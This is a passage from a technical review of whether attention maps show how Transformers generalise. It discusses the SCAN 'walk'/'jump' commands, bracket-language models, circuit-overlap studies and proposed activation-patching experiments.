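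This problem is mostly absent for short inputs. The SCAN model has four heads and vectors of 256 numbers, so each value vector has 64 numbers if the heads divide them equally, as is usual. The longest SCAN command has nine words, so only one row of weights gives a particular output unless the value vectors happen to be related in a special way. For "walk around left", the three value vectors would have to lie on one straight line. It is more likely that two value vectors are almost the same, in which case shifting weight between them barely changes the output.

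Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace also applies here. An equivalent row may exist mathematically even though the head's queries and keys cannot produce it.

### Bracket languages

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that training does produce such variety in Transformers. They used strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". To predict the next closing bracket, a model must know which opening bracket is the last unmatched one. The obvious attention map puts all the weight on that bracket, and some earlier work had reported maps like this.

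Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can do without it. Suppose that the first layer works out the type and nesting depth of every bracket. A matched pair such as "()" has no bearing on what comes later, so its two contributions to the second layer should cancel. If they did not, inserting enough pairs would drown out the one bracket that determines the answer. Let $s_{(}$ and $s_{)}$ be the attention scores for the two brackets of a pair, and $v_{(}$ and $v_{)}$ their value vectors after the model has subtracted each vector's mean. The model rescales the total to a fixed length, so the denominator of the softmax drops out, and the condition is

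$$e^{s_{(}} v_{(} + e^{s_{)}} v_{)} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_{(} - s_{)} = \ln \frac{\| v_{)} \|}{\| v_{(} \|}.$$

For a matched pair of brackets to cancel, their value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the shorter vector must get proportionally more attention. If the closing bracket's vector is twice as long, the opening bracket needs twice the weight. The task constrains the products of weights and value vectors but leaves the weights largely free. Uniform attention can also work. After the matched pairs cancel, only the unmatched brackets remain in the sum, and the feed-forward part can find the innermost one because the vectors encode depth. In practice, models with attention fixed to be uniform were over 99% accurate.

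Uniform attention might have been possible but rare, so Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted the last closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their maps showed no focus on the last unmatched bracket. To measure how much the maps varied, they trained 40 copies from different random weights and added up the squared differences between pairs of maps for a string of 16 brackets. The sums averaged 2.20 with information about position and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

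The total of 2.20 over a whole map shows that the copies agree little more than random maps do, but not that each copy has a sharp pattern of its own. Two rows that concentrate on different tokens differ by 2 on this measure, so we would also expect this total from fairly even rows that differ modestly. When the team fixed the first layer's output, the average fell to 0.24, so much of the copies' freedom to differ came from that output.

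On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, the models did much worse. Models in which matched brackets came closer to cancelling did better, and a penalty that encouraged cancelling improved them further. The degree of cancelling, which depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, therefore predicted how well a model generalised to longer strings, while the attention maps alone gave little sign of how the models worked.

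### Evidence from 2026

Recent work on language models supports both sides. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, asked a language model to write short Python programs that predict a head's attention map from the text alone. They scored each program by dividing the overlap between the two maps (the sum of the smaller weights) by their union (the sum of the larger ones). For maps whose rows add up to one, this score has a simple relation to the average total variation distance:

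$$\text{score} = \frac{1 - D_{\mathrm{TV}}}{1 + D_{\mathrm{TV}}}.$$

The best programs averaged 0.79 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which means they put roughly 12% of the attention in the wrong place. The fit was worst for BERT, the only one of the four models in which words attend in both directions, as they do in Jiang and colleagues' encoder.

The team then ran the models with the programs' maps in place of the real ones, starting with the best-fitting heads. Replacing up to 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce scores on six multiple-choice tests. Each test had 200 questions, so a loss of a few points on any one test could go unnoticed. A more serious problem is that in two smaller models, deleting the same heads worked about as well until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. For those models, the result mostly shows that the tests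 don't depend on these heads. In the Llama model, using the programs' maps preserved scores better than deleting the heads.

Hayes and colleagues also tried programs of the wrong kind, such as one that follows syntax in a head that normally attends to the first token. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had changed. Attention in these models is therefore not arbitrary, since even a dispensable head can cause great damage if it attends to the wrong tokens.

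A KL divergence can also predict errors without explaining them. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, computed how far each head's row *P* over *T* tokens is from an even row *U*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U) = \ln T - H(P).$$

This measures how concentrated the attention is on a single input. The rows (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) are both 0.46 nats from an even row, although they are 1.46 nats from each other. A simple classifier used the averages for all heads to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, it ranked the correct one higher about 84% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 78% to 80% of the time on questions that require combining facts.

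That signal is useful, but van Dijk offers two opposing explanations for it. A model that lacks knowledge might spread its attention evenly, or it might concentrate on misleading words. The classifier can give each head a positive or negative weight, so it works under either explanation. No small group of heads accounts for the signal, since removing the 50 heads with the most influence on the classifier did not hurt its performance. Its figure on TriviaQA rose from 0.858 to 0.872.

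In other cases, attention doesn't distinguish success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions that begin with "Do not" and forbid a particular word. Among the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, the model gave that word in the instruction 1.1% of its attention when it broke the instruction and 1.2% when it followed it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These are averages over all heads and layers, so a few heads could still differ.

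Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found that attention heads associated with looking back to a word's earlier occurrences can matter in one model and hardly at all in another. They asked 15 language models to classify nouns as living or nonliving and repeated each noun four times among others. All seven base models, trained only to predict text, grew more confident in the right answer with repetition, however many words came in between. The eight models further trained to follow instructions gained less, and two of them did worse on the last repetition than on the first. When Ren and Wang switched off the heads, the effect of repetition shrank sharply in the base models only. They conclude that the instruction-trained models depend more on how later processing evaluates the context.

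### Comparing two inputs

Comparing the maps for "walk around left" and "jump around left" avoids the central objection of Jain and Wallace, which relied on alternative weights that the model had not computed. The model computed both maps in this comparison, and whether it distributes attention similarly over the two commands doesn't depend on whether other weights would have given the same answers. The differences that Wen and colleagues found between copies of a model don't matter here either, because both maps come from one copy.

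The objection applies again when someone uses the divergence to explain why the model succeeds. A bracket model that spreads its attention evenly has identical maps for "([" and "[(", so the divergence between them is zero. The model still correctly closes the first with "]" and the second with ")", and the zero divergence doesn't explain either answer.

To test how much the SCAN model relies on its maps, one could take the trained 20x model, replace its encoder maps with even ones, and measure its accuracy on Add Jump. If accuracy hardly changed, a divergence of 0.001 nats would describe something the model doesn't depend on. The maps would have to be replaced after training, because a model trained with even attention could learn another way to solve the task. A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because later layers would be receiving mixtures unlike any they received in training.

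A finer test would reverse Jain and Wallace's search by looking for the closest weights that change the answer, rather than the most distant weights that leave it unchanged. Suppose the smallest single-row change that produces a wrong action for "jump around left" is 0.5 nats. The SCAN model's matching rows differ by at most about 0.036 nats, so the difference in any one row would be far too small to change the answer on its own. If 0.01 nats were enough, the average difference of 0.001 nats could hide one that changes the answer. Small changes in many rows can also add up, so the search should eventually cover all the maps together.

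The comparison should also include the value vectors. Reporting the length of each token's contribution alongside its weight, for each pair of matching rows, would show if "jump" gets the same attention as "walk" but contributes much less. The result is easiest to interpret in the first layer, before attention has mixed information from different words. In later layers, it takes experiments on the model's circuits to find out whether the model uses its heads' outputs in the same way for both commands.

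## Do matching attention maps show that the same circuitry is reused?

Matching attention maps do not by themselves show that a model uses the same circuit for two inputs. The encoder's maps cover only its routing, while a circuit can also include feed-forward layers and parts of the decoder. Getting from a small KL divergence to the claim that a model applies what it knows about "walk" to "jump" takes an argument with three steps:

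1. The encoder maps for "walk around left" and "jump around left" match, so the model routes information in the same way for both.
2. The model routes information in the same way, so it uses the same circuit.
3. The model uses the same circuit, so it answers "jump around left" correctly.

Each step can fail even when the previous one holds. Recent studies of circuits are relevant to all three steps, though none used SCAN. For "walk" and "jump", the most direct test would be activation patching, which copies an internal quantity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes.

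### From matching maps to the same routing

Encoder attention maps don't include the decoder's cross-attention. In a model that combines familiar parts in new ways, some of the most important routing may happen in cross-attention.

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced such a case in a small Transformer with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and eight heads per layer. Each input contains a question and some definitions, such as "A = red", "B = blue", "D = pink" and "B S D = pink blue pink". The last definition shows that S gives the colour of the symbol after it, then the one before it, then the one after it again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The model got 94% of the test inputs right, although their combinations of symbols and functions did not occur in training.

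Six heads perform most of the computation. The four in the encoder attach positions to colours. For example, they tag "red" with the information that A comes first in the question, and the first "pink" in the definition of S with the information that D comes third. One decoder head then goes through "pink blue pink" to find which position comes next, and another finds the colour with that position in the question and outputs it.

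Comparing only encoder maps would miss both decoder heads. Cross-attention maps would be easy to add for SCAN. The correct answers to "walk around left" and "jump around left" both have eight actions, so the rows line up if the decoder receives the correct preceding actions in both runs.

Maps can also mislead within the encoder, because they show which positions a head attends to, not what information is stored there. In the model that Tang and colleagues studied, one encoder head attends from "red" to "A". The answer depends on A's place in the question, which an earlier head had stored at "A", but from the map alone one would probably guess that the head moves A's identity.

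### From the same routing to the same circuit

A model can also route information identically for two inputs and do the computation that determines the output elsewhere. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives an exact construction of this kind. It uses rows of binary cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

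Gray proved that a single Transformer layer can compute any elementary cellular automaton rule. One head fetches the left neighbour and another fetches the right, both by position alone. The feed-forward part then applies the rule with eight neurons, exactly one of which is active for each pattern of a cell and its two neighbours.

In this construction the attention maps are the same for every input, so the KL divergence between any two inputs' maps is zero. The maps can also be the same for all 256 rules, since only the output weights of the feed-forward part depend on the rule, so they can't be used to tell which rule the layer computes. Any two inputs use the same heads and the same feed-forward part, but they activate different neurons wherever their patterns differ. Whether they share a circuit therefore depends on whether we compare whole components or individual neurons.

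The proof shows that a Transformer can implement this solution, but training may not find it. Still, a SCAN model could plausibly split the computation in a similar way, with heads that attend by position and feed-forward layers that distinguish "around" from "opposite".

#### Different causes of the same weight

Identical attention weights can also have different causes upstream. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the vectors that earlier layers have produced at two positions. A standard decomposition splits the product behind their attention score into separate channels:

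$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_r \sigma_r \,(x_i \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j).$$

Channel *r* contributes to the score when $x_i$ has a component along $u_r$ and $x_j$ has one along $v_r$. The channel's strength is $\sigma_r$. Suppose two channels contribute 3 and 0 for one input, and 0 and 3 for another. The total is 3 for both inputs. If the scores for the other tokens also match, the attention weights are the same even though the head is responding to different features.

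Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method for finding which channels matter. When a head attends strongly from one token to another, the method calculates what each earlier component contributed along each channel. It then removes the most influential contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They call the removed contributions signals.

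They applied the method to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. One head in layer 9, which moves the right name to the end of the sentence, appeared in typical circuits from both groups. But the signals that reached this head in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. When the right name came second, the signals marked the name as the second item of a pair. When it came first, they were more general cues about sentence structure.

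A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are less certain than the difference between the signals. For 63% of GPT-2's signals, the description fit the contexts that activated the signal significantly better than random contexts.

The same pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task used many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genealogical distance. But four languages give only six pairs, and three of those pair English with a Romance language, so the difference between English and the other three could produce most of the correlation. Franco and colleagues call this analysis suggestive.

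Matching attention maps are less likely to have separate causes for "jump" than for most words. A model trained on thousands of longer commands containing "walk" and "run" could learn a different signal for each verb and still produce the same attention weights. In the Add Jump task, "jump" never appears in a longer command during training, so the model has no such examples from which to learn a separate signal for it. If the maps for "jump" match those for "walk", it is more likely that the heads respond to a feature the two verbs share, or that their attention doesn't depend on which verb is there.

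### How much circuitry do different inputs share?

Some researchers measure reuse without attention maps. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they scored every component by its estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. A component belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. They defined reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

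They also measured how specific each circuit is to its task, using the specificity gap. This is the drop in a task's accuracy when they switched off its own circuit, minus the average drop when they switched off another task's circuit. Patching every component separately would have been slow, so they approximated it with EAP-IG and RelP.

| Unit and method | Median reuse across examples | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
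|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

If the top 10% of components were chosen at random for each example, no component would come close to appearing in half of the examples, so reuse would be zero. The 88.6% figure is therefore far above chance. But with the same method, switching off another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as switching off the task's own circuit.

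The circuits overlap heavily even when the tasks have little in common. Under EAP-IG, an average of 56% of the components in at least one of two tasks' circuits were in both. If the two circuits are equal in size, each shares about 72% of its components with the other. Much of the 88.6% would therefore appear even for inputs with no common structure. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks, which attention maps leave out, and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

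Neurons show the opposite pattern. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so 3.9% of an example's circuit is still about a thousand neurons. Switching off the recurring neurons hurt performance on their own task much more than on other tasks, except for the name-finding task. Parallel inputs seem to share a large set of general-purpose components and a small set of task-specific neurons, which is roughly what one would expect from Gray's construction.

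Measured reuse depends almost as much on the method used to find the circuits as on the unit. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, which is less than the overlap between the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks. Highly reused components also weren't necessarily important. Those that recurred across logic problems had little more effect on accuracy than random components of the same number and type.

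Earlier work treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. For example, 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for finding the right name were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani argue that, without a comparison with unrelated tasks, one cannot tell from this overlap whether the two tasks share a method or merely need the same basic components.

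#### Reference points for overlap

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade texts. For each grading task, they traced the circuit of most influential connections between components, then traced it again for two reworded prompts. One prompt changed only the instruction, and the other also changed labels, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table compares the top 200 connections in each new circuit with the top 200 in the original, giving the number they share as a percentage of all the connections in either set.

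| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 73.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of sentences | 66.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 74.9 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 55.0 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of sentences | 54.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 53.5 | 44.4 |

They compare these values with three others. Circuits traced on two halves of the same data overlap by 65% to 80%, which they treat as an effective ceiling. Circuits for different grading tasks overlap by 24% to 49%, and random connections by at most 5%. Rewording the instruction for Qwen therefore changed the circuit about as much as a new sample of examples would. Renaming the labels lowered several values to about the level for different tasks, although the prompt's meaning stayed the same.

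Overlap between circuits can exceed this ceiling. When Feldhus and colleagues used the same number of examples for every model, circuits from two halves of Gemma's grammaticality data overlapped by only 34.9% among the top 100 connections, compared with 56.2% when the instruction was reworded. The halves are smaller and share no examples, whereas rewording the instruction leaves the sentences to be graded unchanged. For SCAN, the corresponding ceiling would be the overlap between circuits from two halves of the "walk" commands. The fairest comparison of "walk" with "jump" would use the same number of commands.

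#### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids having to decide which connections belong to a circuit. For each group *s* of similar inputs, every connection *e* gets a number, which is the average change in a performance measure *L* when Sun removes that connection from the model *M*:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[L(M \text{ without } e) - L(M)\right].$$

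The full list of these numbers is the group's soft circuit. To compare two groups, Sun ranks each group's connections by importance and computes the correlation *K* between the two rankings. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if *K* is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if the average *K* between two randomly drawn groups exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

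For "walk" and "jump", α-equivalence is the more useful definition. The other definition allows the same group to come up twice, and the correlation is then 1. With two equally likely groups, this happens half the time, so the average is (1 + *K*)/2, where *K* is the correlation between the "walk" and "jump" circuits. A *K* of 0.2 would therefore give a stability of 0.6.

A rank correlation also gives the order of unimportant connections as much weight as the order of important ones. Gemma-2-2B, one of Sun's models, has over 79,000 connections, and most of them probably matter little for any one task. Noise in the order of these unimportant connections could lower the correlation between two groups even if they share every important connection.

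### From the same circuit to the right answer

Sun's experiments offer some support for the third step. A model that has learned addition should process 6-digit plus 2-digit problems like 2-digit plus 6-digit ones. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits for problems with a much longer first number clustered separately from circuits for problems with a much longer second number. Accuracy was 70% for 6-digit plus 2-digit problems and 47% for the reverse. But this is a correlation, and the order of the numbers could affect the circuit and the accuracy separately.

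A model should reuse a circuit only when the task calls for it. Sun tested another model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions with and without parentheses. If "not" is the only operator, parentheses never change the answer, but the model still used different circuits when they were present, and adding them reduced its performance by 40%. If the expressions also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed here too, but performance was much steadier.

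A model can also apply the same circuit consistently and get the wrong answer each time. In Tang and colleagues' definitions, the function symbol always comes second, as in "A S B". When they moved it to the front, as in "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. They infer that the model always treats the second symbol as the function, so it presumably kept using a procedure that no longer fit the input. Similarly, a model trained on SCAN that processed "jump" with exactly the same circuit as "walk" could output WALK wherever JUMP belongs.

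Right answers also don't show that a model uses a shared rule. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a Transformer to translate English into Japanese. It had three encoder layers and four heads, like the SCAN model. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

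The whole model translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka found a subnetwork inside it that scored 91.4% by learning which weights to switch off. To test whether the subnetwork relied on grammar, they removed information from its internal vectors. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they removed all information about where phrases begin and end, but fell much less when they removed only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. A model that relied entirely on the grammatical rule should have failed completely in both cases, so they conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on some other solution.

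The search used sentences of the new type to decide which weights to keep, so the subnetwork benefited from examples that the original model never saw, and its 91.4% is not a pure measure of generalisation. The result still shows that high accuracy on new combinations can come from a mixture of solutions, only some of which follow the general rule.

### Causal tests for "walk" and "jump"

Causal tests on the SCAN models that Jiang and colleagues compared would take little compute. They need at least one model that fails on "jump", such as the one trained on the original data, and one that succeeds, such as the 20x model. There are only twelve encoder heads, so one can patch every component exactly instead of using the approximations that gave Li and Subramani conflicting circuits.

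It helps to score two parts of the answer separately. One is the arrangement, meaning whether turns and verb actions come in the right order. The other is the identity of the verb actions, JUMP or WALK. Let $a^W$ and $v^W$ be a head's attention weights and value vectors for "walk around left", and $a^J$ and $v^J$ those for "jump around left". Patching the map or the content changes a head's output in the "jump" run to

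$$o_i^{\text{map}} = \sum_j a^W_{ij} v^J_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad o_i^{\text{content}} = \sum_j a^J_{ij} v^W_j.$$

#### Patching the maps

In the failing model, the first test is to replace all twelve maps in the "jump" run with those from "walk". If that corrects the answer, patching one layer or head at a time can help locate where the routing went wrong. The maps from "look around left" should then also correct it, since "look" has the same role, while those from "walk opposite left" should not. If maps from any familiar command correct the answer, the patch helps by removing something disruptive in the "jump" maps, and the particular routing matters less.

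The same patch is nearly useless in the 20x model because its maps for the two commands differ by only 0.001 nats, so swapping them should change very little whether or not the model depends on attention. A more informative donor is "jump opposite left", which has the same length and verb but a different structure. Its correct answer is LTURN LTURN JUMP. If imposing its maps on "jump around left" produces that answer, the encoder's attention carries the difference between the two constructions. If the model still answers "jump around left" correctly, something else carries the difference, and the match between the "walk" and "jump" maps explains little about the model's success.

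#### Patching the content

The second patch keeps the "jump" maps and inserts the value vectors from "walk around left". If the later components handle both verbs the same way, WALK should replace JUMP and the turns should stay where they are. The opposite patch, which puts the "jump" value vectors into the "walk" run, is more useful in the failing model. If the output becomes wrong even though the attention maps come from a familiar command, the "jump" value vectors are at least part of the problem.

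The decoder may keep producing JUMP even after the value vectors have changed, because the verb's own embedding still reaches later layers through the residual connection. Copying the encoder's final vector at the verb's position would test that route. Value vectors in one layer also affect the queries and keys in the next, so the test isolates content only if the later attention maps stay fixed.

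Tang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They swapped the places of A and B in the value vectors of an early encoder head, while freezing the queries of the decoder head that picks the output. The decoder head's attention moved from the right colour to the other one, as they had predicted, and randomly shuffling the places did not have this effect. The model's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. The output changed less consistently than the attention because other heads also contribute to the output.

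Gray tested for a similar separation by changing the input instead of the internals. A second model received five integers and named the two operators that linked them. When Gray changed the numbers to fit a different second operator, the model named the new operator in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the operator. When Gray changed the numbers behind the first operator, the model's answer for the second stayed the same in 94% to 100% of cases. In SCAN, the analogous result would be that "walk" and "jump" affect only which actions appear, while "around" and "opposite" affect only how those actions are arranged. This kind of test shows what the output depends on, but showing which components are responsible requires patching.

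#### Removing heads

A third test replaces each head's output with its average over many commands and records how much accuracy falls on "walk" and on "jump" commands. If the model uses the same circuit for both, the same heads should matter for both. The results form two lists of twelve numbers, which one can compare with a rank correlation, as Sun does. The test should also include the feed-forward blocks and the decoder's heads.

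Removing one head at a time can miss a circuit that has redundant heads. Tang and colleagues found that no single head was essential to their model, because several heads supported each step. They also tried keeping one head's contribution to a later component and removing the others. This works when several heads supply the same information, since any one of them is enough, but it fails when a component needs different information from two heads. In that case, removing one head at a time is the better test. The SCAN encoder has only twelve heads, so one could test all 4,096 subsets.

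Removing parts of a network can damage its performance whatever those parts do, so the experiment needs a control that removes the same number of parts. Feldhus and colleagues removed the ten components of Qwen2.5-7B that different forms of grading share, and accuracy on a test of factual claims went from 81.5% to 84.0%. When they removed ten other components at random, accuracy fell to 48.0% on average. The grading components were thus much less important for this test than typical ones.

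#### What the outcomes would mean

Every test should also include two control pairs. "Walk around left" and "look around left" both occur in training, so they show how much their attention maps should agree when the model has learned both commands. "Jump around left" and "jump opposite left" show how much agreement comes from general mechanisms alone.

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
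| "Walk" maps in the "jump" run, failing model | Answer becomes correct | Routing caused the failure |
| | Answer stays wrong | The content or the decoder is at fault, perhaps along with the routing |
| "Jump opposite left" maps in the "jump around left" run, 20x model | Answer becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP | Encoder attention determines the arrangement |
| | Answer stays correct | The arrangement does not depend on this difference in attention |
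| "Walk" content in the "jump" run, 20x model | Only the verb actions change | Later components treat the two verbs alike |
| | The turns change too | The model processes the verbs differently after attention |
| Removing heads, 20x model | Same heads matter for both verbs, with less agreement for "around" and "opposite" | The verbs share a circuit specific to the construction |
| | Same heads matter for every command | The shared heads are general machinery |
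| | Different heads matter for each verb | The circuits differ even though the maps match |

Some patches will produce an answer that fits none of these rows, such as a string of random turns. These answers are weak evidence about how the model normally works, because the patched vectors may be unlike any from training. Patching a smaller part of the model, or blending the two runs gradually, makes such answers less likely.

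The tests should also cover many commands and several retrained copies of each model, especially the 2x one. If the "walk" maps corrected most of the 2x model's wrong answers and left its right ones unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence for the role of attention than the fall in divergence from one training set to the next.
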